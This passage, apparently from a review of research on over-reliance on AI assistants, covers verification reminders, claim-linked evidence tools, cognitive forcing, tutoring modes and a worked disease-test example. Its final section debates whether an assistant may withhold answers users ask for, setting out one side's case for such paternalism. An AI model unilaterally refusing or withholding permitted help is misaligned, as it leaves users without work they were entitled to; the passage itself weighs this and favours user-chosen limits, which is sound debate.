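| Accepts reluctantly | 50% | 16% | 3.1 |

The ratio nearly doubles from the first user to the last, although they are equally good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. A rise in the ratio is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless people also keep adopting correct advice.

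The reminder to verify passed this stricter test on the LSAT questions. People who saw it followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than the control group, and the improvement in the ratio was statistically significant. Surprisingly, this one fixed sentence beat two more elaborate designs, but the result rests on only two questions. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing such a sentence eventually. The large assistants already show similar warnings, and people still accept wrong answers from them.

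Overall accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. People would have scored about 50% by always taking the advice, and 62% by choosing the right answer whenever either their first answer or the advice was right. Most of the further gain they could have made therefore depended on telling right advice from wrong, and none of the designs helped much with that.

### Linking claims to evidence

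Links to sources make answers easier to check, and in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues they lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But a list of sources also reassures people who never open it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that users tend to trust output with references even when the sources are irrelevant or do not exist. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations raised trust although they gave the answer little support.

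One remedy is to show the evidence beside each claim. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits both an assistant's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims. A reader who clicks on a claim in the answer sees the matching claim and evidence from the papers. Relevant claims that the answer left out appear on red cards.

The red cards address omissions, such as leaving the transporter proteins out of an explanation of grapefruit juice and fexofenadine. An answer without a red card may still be incomplete, because the system can miss claims. In tests of its claim extraction, it recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts, but only 62% of those in a second set, which another model had written.

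The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two language-model drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that opened the source passage. With PaperTrail, they trusted the model less (3.68 out of 7, against 4.22) and found the system harder to use (4.48 against 5.05). They changed the two drafts by about the same amount.

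Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people using PaperTrail became more cautious but relied on the model just as much. This is hard to judge because they measured reliance by comparing the words in the original and edited drafts. Someone who corrected one false number would count as relying on the draft almost completely, while someone who polished every sentence but missed the number would seem independent. The study shows that PaperTrail did not make people rewrite more, but it can't show whether they caught more errors.

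The participants also had little time to check anything, because they had about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Detailed evidence may be more useful to people who have more time and know the subject, although several participants just wanted to read the papers themselves, which is work the tool is meant to save them.

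### Asking for the reader's own answer first

A reader who has to answer before seeing the assistant's reply can't simply copy it. Researchers call this and similar obstacles cognitive forcing. According to de Jong, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on average, mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. In de Jong's own later experiment, people engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason about the problem and otherwise followed the AI, so the design helps least when people find the problem too hard.

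Some of the reduction may again come from bias. Berger and colleagues found that people who have committed to an answer tend to stick to it, so asking for an answer first could make people more stubborn as well as more thoughtful. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also lists under-reliance and extra mental effort among the drawbacks of cognitive forcing.

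Their own study suggests why thinking first might still help. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked on quizzes, a summary and a travel plan with an assistant whose replies contained planted errors. People who accepted few of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted, while people who accepted many tended to skip the reading and copy whole sections. Some of the latter hesitated over an error and asked the assistant about it, but accepted it anyway. These are correlations, and they may reflect how careful people are in general. But they give some support to a design that steps in only when someone starts copying without reading.

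Learners can benefit from answering before the AI does, even if they don't make fewer mistakes that day. Answering first gives them practice they would miss if they were handed the answer, and in the nutrition experiments that Trattner cites, it also let people learn from the AI's explanation.

An assistant can also ask readers to explain the answer back. This should expose a false feeling of understanding, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, but the self-explanation prompts that Hodgen and colleagues reviewed had no clear lasting effect on conceptual knowledge. If the assistant also marks the explanation, and it was wrong about stomach acid, it may "correct" a reader who explains the enzyme correctly.

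The effect of any such prompt may wear off. De Jong points out that people learn to dismiss repeated warnings, and could learn to satisfy a reflection prompt without reflecting. Worse, a professional who reflects only when prompted may never form the habit, and would have neither the assistant nor the habit if the tool changed. Nobody has tested either effect over months of work.

### Hints and teaching modes

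A hint gives the reader part of the reasoning and leaves them to work out the rest. Bastani and colleagues' tutor avoided most of the harm of an ordinary chatbot by giving hints, but teachers had designed it for a specific course. Telling a general assistant to behave like a teacher takes less work.

*AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, compared three versions of the same model. One was an ordinary assistant, one was instructed to act as a teacher, and the third was the team's own system, AI Cosmos. In AI Cosmos, the learner works with several AI characters, such as an explainer and a mentor, and for programming can also run and repair code in a workspace. In the programming study, neither the teacher version nor AI Cosmos would give complete solutions.

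| Measure (out of 100) | Ordinary assistant | Teacher instructions | AI Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, gain right after studying (37 people per group) | 15.7 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| Law, gain about four weeks later (18 per group) | 14.7 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Programming, score a week later (17, 18 and 19 people) | 61.5 | 49.8 | 68.0 |

The only clear difference in the table is between AI Cosmos and the ordinary assistant immediately after the law lessons, and it shrinks from 7.0 points to 4.5 after adjusting for people's earlier scores. Four weeks later, chance could easily explain the differences. In law, the group with the teacher instructions did not score reliably higher than the group with the ordinary assistant. It scored lowest in programming, but the groups were so small that the 12-point gap could easily be due to chance.

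The team was also testing its own product, and its samples shrank after the start. It removed 20 of the 131 law students, partly because some had used their system too little. In programming, 100 people took the first test and 54 finished. If the students who quit or were removed differed between the demanding teacher and the easy-going assistant, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

Still, the programming results fit a recurring idea in the research on explanations, that withholding the solution is not enough if learners cannot find out whether their attempts work. People with the workspace could run their code and see it fail. On average, they wrote a substantially complete and correct program for 1.11 of the two final problems, compared with 0.50 for those with only a teacher, a statistically significant difference.

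A teaching mode also has to work for students who want the answer. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between university students and five AI tools. Four of the tools were optional and had teaching rules, such as asking guiding questions. The fifth was an unrestricted assistant that students could use for all their coursework. A language model classified the conversations, and on most measures it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

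Students were mainly looking for answers in 66.5% of conversations with the teaching tools and 92% of those with the unrestricted assistant. They explored ideas in 15.5% of conversations with the teaching tools and 2% of those with the assistant. Almost 60% of the semester's use of one teaching tool fell in a single exam week.

Students may resist a stricter tutor more. One biochemistry course used two tutors in succession. The first asked questions but gave an answer when students pressed for one. The second kept asking guiding questions until students showed understanding. Resistance to guidance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with the first tutor and 0.33 with the second. But students used the second tutor later in the semester, when they were more tired and closer to exams.

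Kobler and colleagues write that students "systematically avoided" guidance, and report that 49% ignored it, 21% rephrased their question and 18% asked for the answer outright. These can't be shares of all the hints, because the average resistance score under the study's formula would then be above 0.4, and the actual average was about 0.23. They also write in the abstract that students often pasted in assignment questions, but the human raters found no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they read.

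The study did not measure learning, and students who ask for an answer are not always failing to learn. One of the tools was built for practice with past exam questions, so students who asked it for questions and feedback were using it as intended. The study does show that a tutor's rules don't determine how students use it. A trial with volunteers in a quiet room may therefore overstate what a teaching mode achieves the night before an exam.

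### One answer in three forms

Suppose that 1% of people have a certain disease. A test detects 90% of those who have it, and wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of those who don't. Someone who has tested positive asks how likely it is that they have the disease. An assistant could answer in any of these ways:

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Full solution | About 15%. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't, 495 test positive. So 90 of the 585 positive results are correct, and 90 ÷ 585 ≈ 0.15. |
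| Solution with a marked check | The same, followed by: "To check the method, imagine that nobody has the disease. Every positive result is then a false alarm, so the answer should come out as 0%. Does it?" |
| Hint | Imagine that 10,000 people take the test. How many of those who test positive have the disease, and how many don't? |

The full solution suits someone who needs the number now, such as a worried patient about to phone the doctor. Beginners may also learn more from a worked example than from getting stuck. But readers have to decide for themselves whether to check the solution, and most will probably read to the end and feel that they understand it.

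The marked check is for someone who will act on the answer and has half a minute to verify it. It works because it separates the right method from a common wrong one. Many people would answer 90%, the share of cases the test detects. That method ignores how common the disease is, so it would still give 90% if nobody had the disease. The right method would then give 0%, because all 500 positive results would be false. The check won't catch an arithmetic slip, such as adding 90 and 495 to get 595, and an assistant that misunderstands a problem may propose a check that its own mistake would pass. Readers therefore have to see for themselves why the answer must be 0% when nobody has the disease.

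The hint suits a student who will have to solve such problems alone. It gives the step that people most often miss, counting people instead of working with percentages, and leaves the arithmetic for the student to practise. It doesn't help someone who can't take the next step, and it irritates someone who only wanted the number. Even the student needs the solution or a check afterwards, or he may go away believing his own wrong answer.

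### What an assistant owes its user

Of these three forms, only the hint withholds something the user asked for. People disagree about whether an assistant should ever do this without being told to. Their dispute is about paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good.

One side holds that an assistant should give people what they ask for and leave learning to them, since adults routinely decide which skills to keep. A man who asks about grapefruit juice may not want to learn pharmacology, and quizzing him first would treat him as a pupil. The assistant also has little information about his situation. He may be in a hurry, or he may know the subject well and want a second opinion.

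The other side replies that a request is an imperfect guide to what a person wants. Many of the chess club members, for example, knew they were asking for too much help. An assistant that always obliges people like them puts their wish of the moment ahead of one they would endorse on reflection. People can also lose abilities without choosing to give them up. Someone who would have objected to losing a skill all at once may never have occasion to object if it fades gradually.

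Much of this disagreement depends on facts. If hints reliably preserved skills that people value, and full answers reliably eroded them, the case for some protection would be strong. The evidence that getting answers reduces practice is fairly good for learners but limited for people who already have a skill, and there is hardly any evidence that hints help maintain such a skill. An assistant that withheld answers from everyone would certainly burden users and might not benefit them. Kobler and colleagues also warn against taking AI away from students, since some depend on it because of a disability or a language barrier, and acknowledge that seeking answers can be a rational response to the pressure students are under.

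Limiting an assistant's answers need not conflict with respecting users' choices when users choose the limit themselves. Someone learning to program could ask an assistant in advance to give only hints, much as a person on a diet keeps chocolate out of the house. The assistant would then be holding the learner to their own decision. A school can have its own reasons to allow only hints, because other people use exam grades to judge what a student can do. A hospital can too, because its patients need doctors who can notice when the software is wrong. In those cases the limit also protects other people, so the objection that it is paternalistic is much weaker.

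Where nobody has made such a choice, an answer with a source passage or a marked check seems the better default. It gives people what they asked for, and those who don't want to check can easily ignore it. But many people will ignore it, so this default gives them little practice at checking. Designs that demand more effort also face a practical difficulty. De Jong points out that an employer who measures output by speed has little reason to pay for a tool that slows people down, and that organisations will be under pressure to switch if a rival product offers the same help without the delay.
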